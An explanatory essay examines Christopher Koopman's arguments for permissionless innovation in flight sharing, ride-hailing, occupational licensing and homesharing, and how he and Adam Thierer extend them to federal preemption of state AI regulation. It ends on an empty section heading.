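# Christopher Koopman's work on permissionless innovation and its application to AI

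## What did Koopman mean by permissionless innovation?

Christopher Koopman is an American lawyer and policy researcher who writes about regulation and new technology. Much of his work defends *permissionless innovation*, the principle that people may by default try new technologies and business models without prior approval, while courts and agencies deal with harms as they occur. From 2014 to 2018 he argued for this principle in taxi markets, home rentals, health care and private aviation, and he and his colleagues later argued for it in artificial intelligence.

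Koopman made most of these arguments at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, where he was a senior research fellow and eventually directed the Technology Policy Program. Judging by the publication list in the Mercatus Center's *Christopher Koopman* profile, he wrote most often about certificate-of-need laws, which require hospitals and clinics to get state approval before opening or expanding. By May 2018 he had moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, where he became executive director. That center's *Christopher Koopman* biography now lists him as chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that works on policy for emerging technologies.

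Koopman took much of his vocabulary from Adam Thierer, a colleague at the Mercatus Center with whom he wrote about online platforms. Thierer supplied the general theory, and Koopman mostly applied it to particular rules and trades. The two had similar careers. According to the Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer* profile, Thierer worked there from 2010 to 2022, after posts at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation. He then joined the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington.

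### From Cerf's phrase to Thierer's default

The phrase began with Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols. In 2009 Cerf was arguing for net neutrality, a policy that would stop internet providers from blocking particular services or charging them extra. He said so many new applications had appeared because companies could launch them "without the need to negotiate special arrangements" with those providers. Cerf worried that innovators would need permission from private firms, and government regulation was one way to prevent that.

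In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, Thierer (2016) applies the phrase to permission from government. He asks whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they release what they have made, which he calls the "permission question." He rejects the *precautionary principle*, under which a new technology stays restricted until its developers show that it is safe. Thierer would allow experiments by default unless someone makes "a compelling case" that a new technology will bring serious harm, which moves the burden of proof from the inventor to the would-be regulator.

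The choice also affects when government acts. Licences and product approvals are *ex ante* rules, which a business must satisfy before it starts, while lawsuits and fines are *ex post* remedies, which follow the harm. Thierer prefers *ex post* remedies because he thinks societies learn to make things safer by trial and error, and people can't learn this way if they aren't allowed to try. He adds that the losses from a prohibition are hard to see, since nobody can count the services that never opened.

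Not everyone used the phrase as Koopman did. In June 2014, Geoffrey Manne, a scholar of law and economics, complained that people were stretching it to mean freedom from private contracts as well. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, cited as examples Cerf's net neutrality statement and a television start-up that did not want to ask broadcasters for their content. He observed that nobody objects to a tenant needing a landlord's "permission". After someone told him that Cerf had coined the term, Manne added an update conceding that his own version, which covered only government permission, was the "bastardized" one, though he still thought it the better idea.

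Koopman credits Cerf with the concept but uses Thierer's meaning. He told Congress that the internet let entrepreneurs offer new services without first seeking regulators' approval, a definition that follows a sentence in Thierer's book almost word for word.

### What the default leaves in place

Innovators must still obey the law under permissionless innovation. Fraud and theft remain illegal whatever the technology, and a company that injures a customer can be taken to court. Thierer calls the idea an "aspirational goal" and says it is not absolutist. He lists the legal constraints that already apply to internet-connected household devices: privacy torts, product-defect suits, federal health and safety rules, and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices.

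He also says precaution makes sense when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives possession of uranium and bazookas as obvious cases for restriction. In other cases, he wants those who propose a restriction to show through benefit-cost analysis that its benefits outweigh the benefits it would forgo.

Part of the case for the default rests on distrust of regulators. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors, and Thierer warns that established companies exploit public fear of new technologies to protect their own products. A recurring tool is *preemption*, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. For example, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer praises, barred states and cities from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet.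 A believer in permissionless innovation may therefore want the central government to have more power to stop local ones from regulating.

### The 2018 testimony

Koopman set out his own version of permissionless innovation before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress on 22 May 2018. His testimony, reproduced in full in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Koopman Testifies Before Joint Economic Committee* (2018), begins in the 1990s, when, he said, both parties made it official policy "to preserve the vibrant and competitive free market" of the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Entrepreneurs could launch first, and the country dealt with harms afterward. He credits this policy with much of the growth that followed.

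The statutory words come from Section 230 of the Communications Act, which also shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Thierer regards this shield as essential to the modern internet because it let platforms operate without the constant threat of legal action. Congress thus refrained from imposing rules in advance and also limited lawsuits, one of the main remedies after harm occurs. The 1990s internet is therefore good evidence that light regulation and rapid growth can go together, but weaker evidence that lawsuits will remedy the harm.

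Koopman next considered online firms that entered older trades. Distance used to keep most people out of markets for legal advice, medical consultations or house moving. The internet removed that barrier, sometimes leaving licensing and other rules as the only barrier. He said regulators treated new services as illegal merely because nobody had foreseen them when the rules were written decades earlier. His main example was an app for sharing flights in small planes.

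### Flytenow and the cork board

*Flight Sharing and the Future of Aviation* (Koopman and Castillo O'Sullivan, 2017) puts the cost of flying as a hobby at about $225 an hour for a pilot who flies 100 hours a year. Private pilots have long filled empty seats with passengers who split the bill, and some found them through notices on cork boards at airports. Flytenow moved the notices online, and Koopman called the site "nothing more than a digital cork board on a smartphone". He told the committee that it had brought together 25,000 pilots and passengers within two years, before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on 30-year-old guidance to declare its pilots "common carriers", meaning businesses that offer transport to the public at large. As a result, pilots without commercial certification were flying illegally.

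The FAA issued the ruling in August 2014, after Flytenow asked whether its plan was lawful. Under the FAA's four-part test, a pilot is a common carrier if they hold out a willingness to carry people or property, from place to place, for compensation. Private pilots normally may not take payment, but one exception lets them recover the passengers' shares of fuel, oil, airport charges and aircraft rental if they pay at least their own share. The FAA counts this money as permitted compensation, so the remaining question was whether a pilot who posted a flight on the site was "holding out" to the public.

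A federal appeals court agreed with the FAA in December 2015. Pillard (2015) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* that anyone could join the site by signing up, so a listing there was an offer to the public. Flytenow shut down soon afterwards, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (ABA Journal, *Flight-sharing company Flytenow's appeal rejected by Supreme Court*).

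Her opinion seriously weakens the cork-board comparison because she distinguished between audiences, whatever the medium. Pilots could still invite "defined and limited groups", and she thought an email among friends would probably be fine. The FAA's *Sharing Aircraft Operating Expenses in Accordance with 14 CFR § 61.113(c)* (2020) makes the same distinction. A post in a book club's private Facebook group may be acceptable, as may a notice on an airport board if it targets a limited group, but an advertisement in a local newspaper is not. Koopman is right that the old guidance never contemplated the information-sharing power of the internet, but the FAA had already rejected a print version of this business model in 1985, when it objected to a scheme that matched pilots with passengers through brochures.

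Koopman has a better case on the FAA's consistency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the dispute in *General Aviation* (2021). It found that the FAA said in 1964 that passengers' contributions to operating costs were not carriage for compensation, and officials admitted that some past statements may have been confusing. Koopman also argued in *Defining Common Carriers*, a 2017 working paper, that the FAA's definition of a common carrier conflicts with the common law, the judge-made rules from which the term comes. The appeals court did not decide that point, because Flytenow raised it too late. On the points the court did decide, Pillard wrote that the panel would have upheld the FAA even without the deference that courts then gave to agencies, but Koopman and Castillo O'Sullivan mention only the deference.

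In his testimony, Koopman barely discusses safety when he describes the American ruling. GAO put the rate of fatal accidents in private flying in 2018 at about 1.02 for every 100,000 hours in the air. The commercial rate was only 0.03. Commercial operators must inspect their aircraft more often, test employees for drugs and put each pilot through a flight evaluation. These figures explain why the FAA treats the two kinds of flying differently, but they do not by themselves explain why a pilot may carry a friend and not a stranger, since both face the same risk in the same plane. The FAA argued, and the court accepted, that a stranger who pays for a seat may assume that the pilot has a commercial operator's training and oversight. This is a serious concern, but it is about what passengers know, so a clear warning might address much of it.

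The FAA's later *Letter to Pilots* (2021) is thin evidence that the agency was protecting established operators. In one line, the FAA complains that unauthorised charter flights undercut "the business of legitimate operators", but only after naming the danger to the public. FAA officials also told GAO that safety was their main reason.

Koopman's preferred remedy was for Congress to define common carriage narrowly in law. In October 2018, a few months after he testified, Congress instead told the FAA to issue guidance on expense sharing. The resulting 2020 document restated the agency's position that pilots who advertise shared flights on a website or app open to the public are holding out. The FAA still lists the document as active.

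### Wingly and the move abroad

Third, Koopman argued that innovation blocked in one country will happen in another. He used Thierer's term *innovation arbitrage* to describe how innovators, much like capital, move to places with friendlier rules and play governments off against each other. As evidence, he cited Wingly, a European flight-sharing company that had just raised €2 million and had, he said, 150,000 users and 10,000 pilots in France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

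Wingly shows that such a service could grow where regulators allowed it, but not that anyone moved there. Flytenow closed, and Wingly served Europeans, which doesn't help an American who wants a seat from Boston to Long Island. Arbitrage is more plausible for research and testing, which a firm can do far from its customers. Koopman also pointed to genome editing, driverless cars and commercial drones, citing a 2014 report that Amazon had warned it would take drone research abroad.

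Europe did regulate flight sharing. The EU rule, which Wingly quotes for its own pilots, exempts cost-shared flights from the commercial regime if private individuals run them, everyone on board including the pilot shares the direct cost, and no more than six people take part. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority describes its version as a derogation, an exception to rules that otherwise apply, and its *Cost sharing flights* adds that the pilot must pay at least an equal share.

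The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also drew up a safety charter with the platforms. Its *Annex to the Safety Charter* contains a notice warning passengers that a cost-shared flight carries more risk than an airline flight and that the pilot and aircraft do not undergo the same continuous checks. Platforms that sign the charter also agree to share safety data with regulators, according to EASA, and the charter comes with a checklist and online training for pilots. Koopman openly praised EASA for extending its existing regulations and working with Wingly on safety. But these measures were tailored conditions set in advance, and the passenger notice directly addressed the FAA's concern that passengers do not know what they are buying.

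It is harder to say whether it works. One platform told GAO that it had carried around 38,000 passengers with no reported accidents. If each flight carried two of them for an hour, that makes 19,000 flight hours, in which private flying at the American accident rate would produce about 0.2 fatal accidents. A clean record is therefore what one would expect even if these flights were no safer than other private flights. Of the 15 pilots' groups, companies and flying clubs that GAO interviewed, seven wanted the FAA to allow online matching, including all four companies that had built flight-sharing apps. Eight did not, including six of the seven professional organisations. FAA officials also said that Europe's private aviation market is very different from America's.

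Koopman ended his testimony by asking for "some tolerance for mistakes, failures, and learning". He granted that lawmakers often have serious and legitimate reasons to require approval, and that approval can address many of them, but he objected that it reduces innovation and growth. He did not say which mistakes would be too serious to tolerate. Thierer's criteria help only a little in deciding this, since a plane crash is tangible and irreversible but improbable on any given flight.

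Koopman and Castillo O'Sullivan had made more specific proposals in a brief six months earlier. They proposed that the FAA let the platforms start on a small scale, away from busy airports, then study the results and set a timetable for expansion. Their alternative was to copy the European charter. Either plan would have let Flytenow operate on terms the FAA had approved beforehand.

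## Can online ratings replace licences and consumer protection rules?

The FAA's best argument against Flytenow was that a stranger who pays for a seat may not know how little oversight the pilot has. Many consumer protection rules are based on the same concern, that sellers know more than buyers. In two papers written at the Mercatus Center, Koopman and his colleagues argued that the internet had largely removed this problem because customers could now read earlier customers' reviews. They wanted governments to loosen many of these rules for both established and new businesses.

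### The case against the old rules

Koopman wrote the earlier paper, *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* (2014), with Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the center, and Thierer. The *sharing economy* means online platforms such as Uber and Airbnb that match people offering rides, rooms or services with people who want them. Koopman and his co-authors credited these platforms with overcoming market imperfections "without recourse to traditional forms of regulation".

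In the law journal version, Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) explain why rules can outlive their purpose. A taxi company gains a lot from keeping a rival out, while each passenger loses only a little, so the companies organise and the passengers don't. Regulators also depend on the companies for information, and staff move back and forth between the two. New York had 21,000 licensed taxis in 1931 but only 12,799 in 2006, when the city had about a million more people. Protected companies can charge more and have less reason to improve. Koopman and his co-authors say taxi companies tended to install card readers only when regulators ordered them to, while Uber and Lyft took cards voluntarily.

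Taxi companies complained that they still had to obey rules the newcomers escaped. Koopman and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate problem, but they propose "deregulating down", which means relaxing the rules for taxis too. Insurance, contracts and lawsuits would deal with accidents and bad behaviour. They cite a poll in which 93 percent of economists agreed that competition from Uber and Lyft makes consumers better off. However, the economists were asked about firms competing "on equal footing regarding genuine safety and insurance requirements", without restrictions on prices or routes. They were endorsing open competition under common safety rules, which is less deregulation than Koopman and colleagues propose.

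Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) gave sharper examples in *The Sharing Economy*, their comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. They described a proposal in Washington, D.C. to make ride-sharing firms charge at least five times the taxi fare. Its drafters said they wanted a service that "does not directly compete with or undercut taxicab service". In Las Vegas, officials had tried roadside checkpoints, giant signs and a complaint system to stop taxi drivers taking tourists the long way from the airport. Uber could check any complaint against an electronic record of the trip, but it was banned there. This is a strong example, but it supports trip records more than star ratings, since a tourist may not know which route is shorter.

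### The lemons problem, with numbers

The economist George Akerlof described the *lemons problem* in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars in a town are good and half are bad. A good car is worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 4 to a buyer and 2 to its owner. Every sale would create a gain of 2, shared by buyer and seller. But if buyers can't tell the cars apart, they will offer at most the average value, which is 7. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they leave, buyers know that only bad cars remain and won't pay more than 4.

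Now suppose that buyers can see ratings. All the good cars earn the top rating, but so does a share *f* of the bad ones. A top-rated car is then worth, on average:

(10 + 4*f*) / (1 + *f*)

Buyers will pay up to 10 for a top-rated car if no bad cars get the top rating, 9 if a fifth of bad cars do, and 8 if half do. Sellers of good cars won't accept less than 8, so they leave the market again if the share rises above half. Ratings can therefore be quite inaccurate and still keep good cars on sale, since at that limit one top-rated car in three is bad. But if nearly every seller has five stars, *f* is close to 1 and buyers again offer only about 7.

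Ratings also have an advantage over licences in this example. A licence that kept bad cars off the market would bring the good ones back, but it would also prevent worthwhile trades in which people knowingly buy a bad car at a low price. And if the licence cost sellers more than 2 per car, it would cancel the gain from selling good ones.

Thierer, Koopman and colleagues (2016), in *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms*, argue that online platforms solve Akerlof's problem. *Reputational feedback mechanisms* are ratings and reviews that buyers and sellers leave about each other for later users. They help people choose and give sellers a reason to behave well. At the time, a Lyft driver whose average fell below 4.6 out of 5 risked losing access to the app, and Lyft never again matched a passenger with a driver they had given three stars or fewer.

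The authors conclude from this that unequal information "is not a legitimate rationale for policy intervention". Elsewhere in the paper they take a more cautious position, which is much easier to defend. They quote an expert who thinks it is impossible to design a rating system that nobody can manipulate, and they say that such systems "will not completely obviate the need for other legal mechanisms".

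Much of the evidence that Thierer and colleagues cite also concerns screening, insurance and fraud investigation rather than ratings. Lyft checked applicants' criminal and driving records and had an experienced driver ride with each newcomer before approving them. The car-rental platform Turo insured owners for $1 million against third-party claims. Airbnb had software that scored every reservation and about 80 people investigating suspicious ones. These are mostly conditions that a platform sets in advance, much as a licensing board does. Thierer and colleagues trust platforms to do this well because platforms earn a share of each sale and lose business if customers are cheated. That is a reasonable argument for private screening, but the good safety record of a platform that uses these measures doesn't prove that ratings alone would have been enough.

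The paper's main safety figure has a similar weakness. Airbnb paid 700 claims from hosts in 2013, when it had about six million guests, a rate of roughly 0.01 percent. Those claims were for damage that guests did to homes, so the figure leaves out injuries to guests and trouble for the neighbours.

Platforms ask for photographs and real names to build trust, but this information can also enable discrimination. A Harvard Business School study found that Airbnb hosts who were not black charged about 12 percent more than black hosts for equivalent rentals. Thierer and colleagues reply that differences in location may explain much of the gap, that competitors can profit where others discriminate irrationally, and that laws against discrimination already exist. The last reply is the strongest, but it relies on the law rather than reputation.

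### From taxis to licensed trades

*Occupational licensing* laws forbid people to work in a trade without government approval. According to a legal brief quoted in the FTC comment, they covered 5 percent of American workers in the 1950s and 30 percent by 2014. In March 2016, Koopman sent the paper on ratings to a North Carolina legislative subcommittee that was reviewing the state's licensing boards. In his covering letter, he made what he called "a single point", that without a licence requirement, consumers would still have ways to learn about the people they hire (Koopman 2016).

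Koopman searched Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, for the licensed professions in Raleigh and found 4,634 listings with tens of thousands of reviews. In his view, the rationale for licensing was "disappearing as technology provides new solutions to old problems". He also rejected the idea that newcomers should have to get a licence merely because existing workers had paid for theirs.

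The Yelp search is weaker evidence than Koopman suggests. All these professions already required a licence, so the reviews mostly compared people who had passed the state's screening and can't show who would enter the trade without licensing. There were nearly 100,000 reviews, but the average listing had fewer than 22. Customers can judge a haircut but not the wiring behind a wall, yet the letter treats all licensed trades alike.

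Koopman's criticism of the licensing boards is stronger. Practitioners often control these boards, so they can decide who may compete with them. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, holding that such boards are not immune from federal antitrust law unless the state actively supervises them. Koopman and colleagues urged the FTC to use antitrust law against the worst local barriers, while accepting that it should allow for legitimate state and local priorities. This would let states keep licences that protect the public while making it harder for boards to use licences against their members' rivals.

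In a later study, published in 2020, the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson tested the choice between licences and ratings more directly, using data from a large online platform for home services. They looked at the dates when the platform began to show that it had verified a worker's licence, and found that customers responded more to reviews and prices than to the licence. Stricter licensing laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

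These results support Koopman on price and choice. They are less informative about safety, because the economists measured satisfaction by ratings and by whether customers used the platform again, and a homeowner may be satisfied with an electrician's work without knowing that it left a fire hazard in the wall.

### Do good ratings mean good sellers?

The value of a reputation is hard to measure because sellers with high ratings may also write better descriptions or take better photographs. In a field experiment on eBay published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning matched collectors' postcards to an established seller's account or a new one. An account with 2,000 positive ratings and one negative earned about 8 percent more than one with ten positive ratings and no negatives. Buyers evidently pay for reputation itself, but the experiment didn't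 test whether sellers deserve their reputations.

A 2008 reform at eBay provides better evidence that ratings change behaviour. Sellers had been retaliating with bad ratings when buyers complained, so eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl followed about 15,000 users from 2006 to 2009. Buyers became noticeably more satisfied after the change, but sellers did not leave the site any faster. The most likely explanation is that the same sellers behaved better once buyers could complain safely. This supports Thierer and Koopman's view that reputation disciplines sellers, but it also means that the discipline depends on the platform's rules.

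Inflated ratings are a more serious problem. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis examined eBay's internal records on close to two million sellers. The median seller had 100 percent positive feedback, and even a seller with 98 percent was in the bottom tenth. Customers complained to eBay's staff three times as often as they left negative ratings, so the ratings missed many unhappy buyers. In terms of the used-car example, *f* is high in this market.

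Nosko and Tadelis then built a better measure by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all their sales, so that sales without a rating lowered the score. The median fell to 67 percent. When eBay moved high-scoring sellers up the search results for a random group of buyers, those buyers were more likely to buy on the site again. So platforms can often identify bad sellers even when the public ratings are nearly useless. But Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay to keep the new score secret, since sellers who knew about it would pester buyers who hadn't left a rating to leave a good one. Customers would then have to trust the platform's private judgement rather than rely on the open exchange of information that Koopman described.

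Other platforms have the same problem. On oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers, average scores rose by a full star between 2007 and 2014. According to *Online Reputation and the Regulation of Information Asymmetries in the Platform Economy* (Ranchordás, 2018), one cause is that Uber passengers give five stars out of guilt, because they fear a driver could lose their job over four. A strict cut-off like Lyft's frightens drivers into behaving well, but it also leads kind passengers to rate less honestly.

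Ranchordás, a legal scholar, adds that platforms may push bad reviews down the page and calculate scores by undisclosed formulas, while drivers can lose their accounts without a chance to contest a rating. Some businesses also publish fake reviews, and in 2016 Britain's competition regulator took action against a marketing company that had posted them. Koopman and colleagues had written that online tools, unlike regulation, "cannot be captured". That is too strong, because a hotel can buy favourable reviews and so corrupt the ratings that are supposed to keep it in check.

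Ranchordás would keep ratings, and accepts that platforms have good reason to encourage honest ones. She proposes *co-regulation*, in which public authorities work with platforms to make their rating systems more transparent. The European Commission took a similar position in 2016. It thought ratings could reduce the need for some regulation, provided people could adequately trust them.

### The Cato Unbound debate

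In early 2015, Koopman defended his position in an online debate hosted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Matthew Feeney of Cato opened the debate, arguing in Cato Unbound's *Level the Playing Field* that governments should deregulate taxis and hotels instead of extending the old rules to their new competitors. The critics were Dean Baker, an economist who co-founded the Center for Economic and Policy Research, and Avi Asher-Schapiro, a journalist who had interviewed Uber drivers.

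Baker agreed with much of the case against taxi regulation. He thought established companies had used it to limit competition and that Uber had improved the service. But he wanted one set of safety rules for everybody. He wrote that a traveller who gets into a cab at an airport at two in the morning should be able to count on working brakes without researching the company first. Feeney answered that ride-sharing firms already had stricter background checks than most taxi companies and had strong reasons to keep passengers safe. He did not address the brakes, and a background check on the driver would not find a fault in the car. Baker replied that if Uber's rules were good, the law should impose them on all of Uber's competitors.

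They also disagreed about traffic. Baker pointed out that taking an Uber instead of a bus slightly delays everyone else on the road, and he suggested fees that would vary by time and place. Feeney called a limit on the number of vehicles "a solution in search of a problem" and preferred to let Uber's prices rise and fall with demand. Baker's argument is stronger in principle, because those prices reflect what passengers will pay, not the delay they cause others. But he didn't estimate the delay, so he did not show that a fee was worth the trouble. He also worried that taxis might go out of business and leave people without credit cards or smartphones stranded, and he suggested cash cards for them.

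The sharpest disagreement was over drivers. Asher-Schapiro described a former marine who joined after hearing Uber's chief executive say that drivers made $100,000 a year. He earned $1,200 a week at first and quit when his pay fell to $400, after Uber had cut its fares. Asher-Schapiro wanted minimum wage and overtime laws to apply. Feeney replied that low pay is not a market failure, and that drivers choose their own hours and can stop whenever they like. That reply is weaker for drivers who borrowed money to buy a car. Drivers also face a lemons problem, in which they are in the buyer's position, because passengers' ratings of drivers don't help a new driver check what Uber has promised about pay. Koopman and colleagues told the FTC that existing laws against deception cover false claims about earnings.

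Koopman's own essay was mostly about the new state laws that made ride-sharing legal. Virginia was about to charge each company $100,000 for a licence and $60,000 a year after that. Uber could easily afford these fees, but a small start-up might not be able to. This is one of his best arguments, because it shows how a company that recently entered a market can benefit from new barriers to entry.

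Koopman replied to Baker and Asher-Schapiro that many of the problems they described were the failings of particular firms, and that each gave a rival a chance to make money by doing better. That is plausible for dirty cars and rude drivers, but it doesn't work for traffic, because a passenger has little reason to pay a rival more to spare other people a delay.

### Rare dangers and harm to other people

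Customers can easily rate courtesy, cleanliness and punctuality because they experience them every time, but their ratings are less likely to reveal rare dangers. Suppose a careful electrician makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 jobs, and a careless one does so once in 1,000. After 20 jobs, 98 percent of the careless electricians would still have a spotless record, and after 200 jobs, 82 percent would. These figures assume that customers notice every mistake at once, but a fault may not start a fire until years after the review.

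A licence may not solve this problem either. An exam that an electrician passed twenty years ago is poor evidence of the quality of their work today, and a taxi permit doesn't ensure that the brakes work unless somebody inspects them. Inspectors can look for faults that customers can't see, and insurers can compare claims across thousands of drivers. Koopman's argument for private insurance therefore applies better to rare dangers than his argument for ratings does.

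The FTC comment describes how insurance for ride-sharing developed. A commercial policy cost $8,000 to $10,000 a year, too much for many part-time drivers. Uber provided $1 million of cover while a passenger was in the car. When the app was on but the car was empty, Uber relied first on the driver's own policy, backed by some extra cover. Some insurers cancelled drivers' policies when they found out about the ride-sharing. In January 2015 insurers began to sell cover for this gap for an extra $6 to $8 a month. Koopman and colleagues argue that the new policies would never have appeared if a few states had not let ride-sharing grow first.

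They may well be right about that, but the gap mattered most to people outside the car. A pedestrian hit by a driver on the way to a pickup had not chosen the driver or seen the rating, and could not have checked the insurance. This is a good reason to make insurance compulsory even when passengers are happy to do without it. States can require insurance without banning the service. Feeney noted that California and Colorado legalised ride-sharing and set insurance requirements at the same time.

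Traffic deaths raise the same issue on a larger scale. Passengers' ratings can't show how ride-hailing affects these deaths, because the people killed or saved are often not passengers. The economists John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived, and found that its arrival was associated with a rise of about 3 percent in traffic deaths. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, using Uber's own data on how many rides people took in each neighbourhood. They estimated that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related traffic deaths in the United States by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent. Their measure is better, because Uber's presence in a city is a poor guide to how much people use it. If they are right, a city that kept Uber out to protect the public may have had more traffic deaths as a result.

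## How did Koopman and Thierer apply the framework to AI?

Making permissionless innovation the default requires someone who can overrule a city that restricts a new service without good reason. In a 2018 paper on Airbnb, Koopman said states should have that power. He and Thierer later wanted Congress to overrule the states on artificial intelligence.

### Airbnb and the case for overruling cities

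In *Land Use and Homesharing Regulation*, Hamilton, Koopman and Zaiac (2018) began with Chicago, which had adopted licences, taxes and fees for short-term rentals in 2016. They wrote that these rules had effectively ended homesharing for many owners. They attributed such rules to political pressure from hotels that want fewer competitors, some homeowners who don't want strangers next door, and housing activists who think Airbnb raises rents. They argued that these groups together can dominate a city council, but that a state legislature hears from so many organised interests that none can easily get its way. They also expected a state's broader electorate to care more about economic opportunity.

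They did not test this theory by comparing the hotel industry's influence at the two levels. State legislatures were also less receptive than the theory suggests. A bill to protect homesharing failed in Texas in 2017, and a similar one failed in Indiana by one vote.

Hamilton and colleagues argued that Airbnb did too little harm to justify the restrictions. They cited a 2017 working paper by the economists Kyle Barron, Edward Kung and Davide Proserpio, in which 10 percent more Airbnb listings raised rents by 0.42 percent, or about $6 on a monthly rent of $1,500. In the version published in 2021, the increase was about 0.18 percent, or less than $3. But listings were growing so fast that Airbnb still accounted for about a fifth of rent growth in the median zip code. Small effects per listing can add up, so "marginal" understated the total. Hamilton and colleagues are more convincing on zoning,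 which stops cities from building homes that would lower rents.

Koopman and Thierer's preferred model was Arizona. In 2016 the state barred cities from restricting short-term rentals as a class, but let them keep rules narrowly aimed at health and safety. Legislators later found that exception too narrow. In 2022, after complaints about party houses, they let cities require permits and suspend them for repeated violations.

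### What Koopman has said about AI

Koopman's early statements on AI were mostly about attitudes to new technology. According to the episode summary of American Potential's 2024 podcast interview *AI's Promise vs. Panic*, he compared fear of AI with people's early suspicion of bicycles and elevators. He acknowledged that AI had risks and asked policymakers for restraint. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he said the institute speaks for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". This is a real problem, since such businesses can't yet lobby for themselves.

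The comparison with bicycles is less useful. People remember the fears that now look silly, so a list of them can't show how often warnings about a new technology were right. Elevators are an odd example for someone who wants regulatory restraint, because American states and cities require regular inspections of them.

Koopman has published little under his own name about federal preemption of AI laws. In a January 2025 op-ed for the Houston Chronicle, he asked whether Texas could "strangle its AI boom before it starts". His clearest statement on preemption is *Trump's AI Action Plan needs support from Congress*, a Washington Examiner op-ed he wrote with Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, after President Trump released an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Koopman and Chilson called on Congress to pass "comprehensive preemption legislation". They argued that AI was "inherently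 interstate commerce" and that a patchwork of state rules would guarantee that American companies lost to Chinese ones. They wrote that California could regulate "surf boards and organic produce", but that for the most important technologies "federal supremacy is existential".

This claim is much broader than the one about Airbnb. Koopman and Chilson did not say which state laws should survive, and they offered no equivalent of Arizona's exception for health and safety. They also gave a different reason for shifting power to a higher level of government. Koopman had wanted states to overrule cities because local interests had captured city governments, but in the op-ed he and Chilson cited the size of the market and competition with China.

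In it, Koopman and Chilson wanted Congress to fund computing power for researchers and give the Department of Homeland Security explicit authority over AI security. They insisted on precise statutes, because vague ones invite "cautious bureaucrats to do nothing and adventurous ones to do too much".

### Proposals from the institute's staff

Koopman's colleagues Chilson and Smith (2025) went into more detail in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which they sent to the White House four months before the plan appeared. They state in the filing that the views are their own and not necessarily the institute's, so it is not evidence of what Koopman thinks.

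They asked the president to declare that AI regulation would be uniform across the country and "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". Government would regulate particular uses of AI, not general-purpose models. Federal agencies would identify which state AI laws made a state ineligible for federal money, including broadband grants. The attorney general would prepare to support lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade.

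Chilson and Smith also proposed a federal *sandbox*, in which companies could try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. They compared it to a programme in Utah. They wanted the federal government to copy something a state had already built, which is a good argument for letting states experiment.

Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy, has separately argued for preemption. He concedes that the proposed wording "may not be perfect" but thinks fragmented regulation would be worse. He takes state officials' united opposition as proof that Congress needs to act. Their opposition alone doesn't prove this, because they would also unite against a bad bill.

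### Thierer's programme

In *Counterpoint*, a 2018 essay in Communications of the ACM, Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan, Koopman's co-author on flight sharing, had already argued for permissionless innovation as "the governing policy for AI technologies". Thierer (2025) presented a much fuller programme to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*.

The framework starts with existing law, since states already have consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws. Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which says these laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. He would let states enforce them against harmful uses of AI within their borders and keep control over AI in policing, schools and elections.

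Congress would override state rules on the development of AI. Thierer gave two main examples:

- **Frontier models.** States could not regulate the most advanced models or the companies that build them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee safety, with more authority and money if Congress chose to provide them.
- **Algorithmic discrimination.** States could not require companies to audit their systems or assess their likely effects in advance. Any such *ex ante* rules would have to be federal.

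He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge the safety of frontier models. This is one of his better arguments, although he places more confidence in federal experts than his earlier writing on regulators would suggest. He also conceded that Congress might consider "light-touch" rules, such as transparency requirements.

Thierer's alternative to formal preemption is a *learning-period moratorium*, which would temporarily bar new AI-specific rules while policymakers study what is needed. The version he described in comments filed for the R Street Institute in April 2025 would limit new mandates from both federal and state governments. According to StateScoop's coverage of one of his House appearances, he offered the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. That law began as a three-year ban, but Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent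 in 2016. Legislators may likewise find it easier to extend an AI moratorium than to decide what should follow it.

### The moratorium and the executive order

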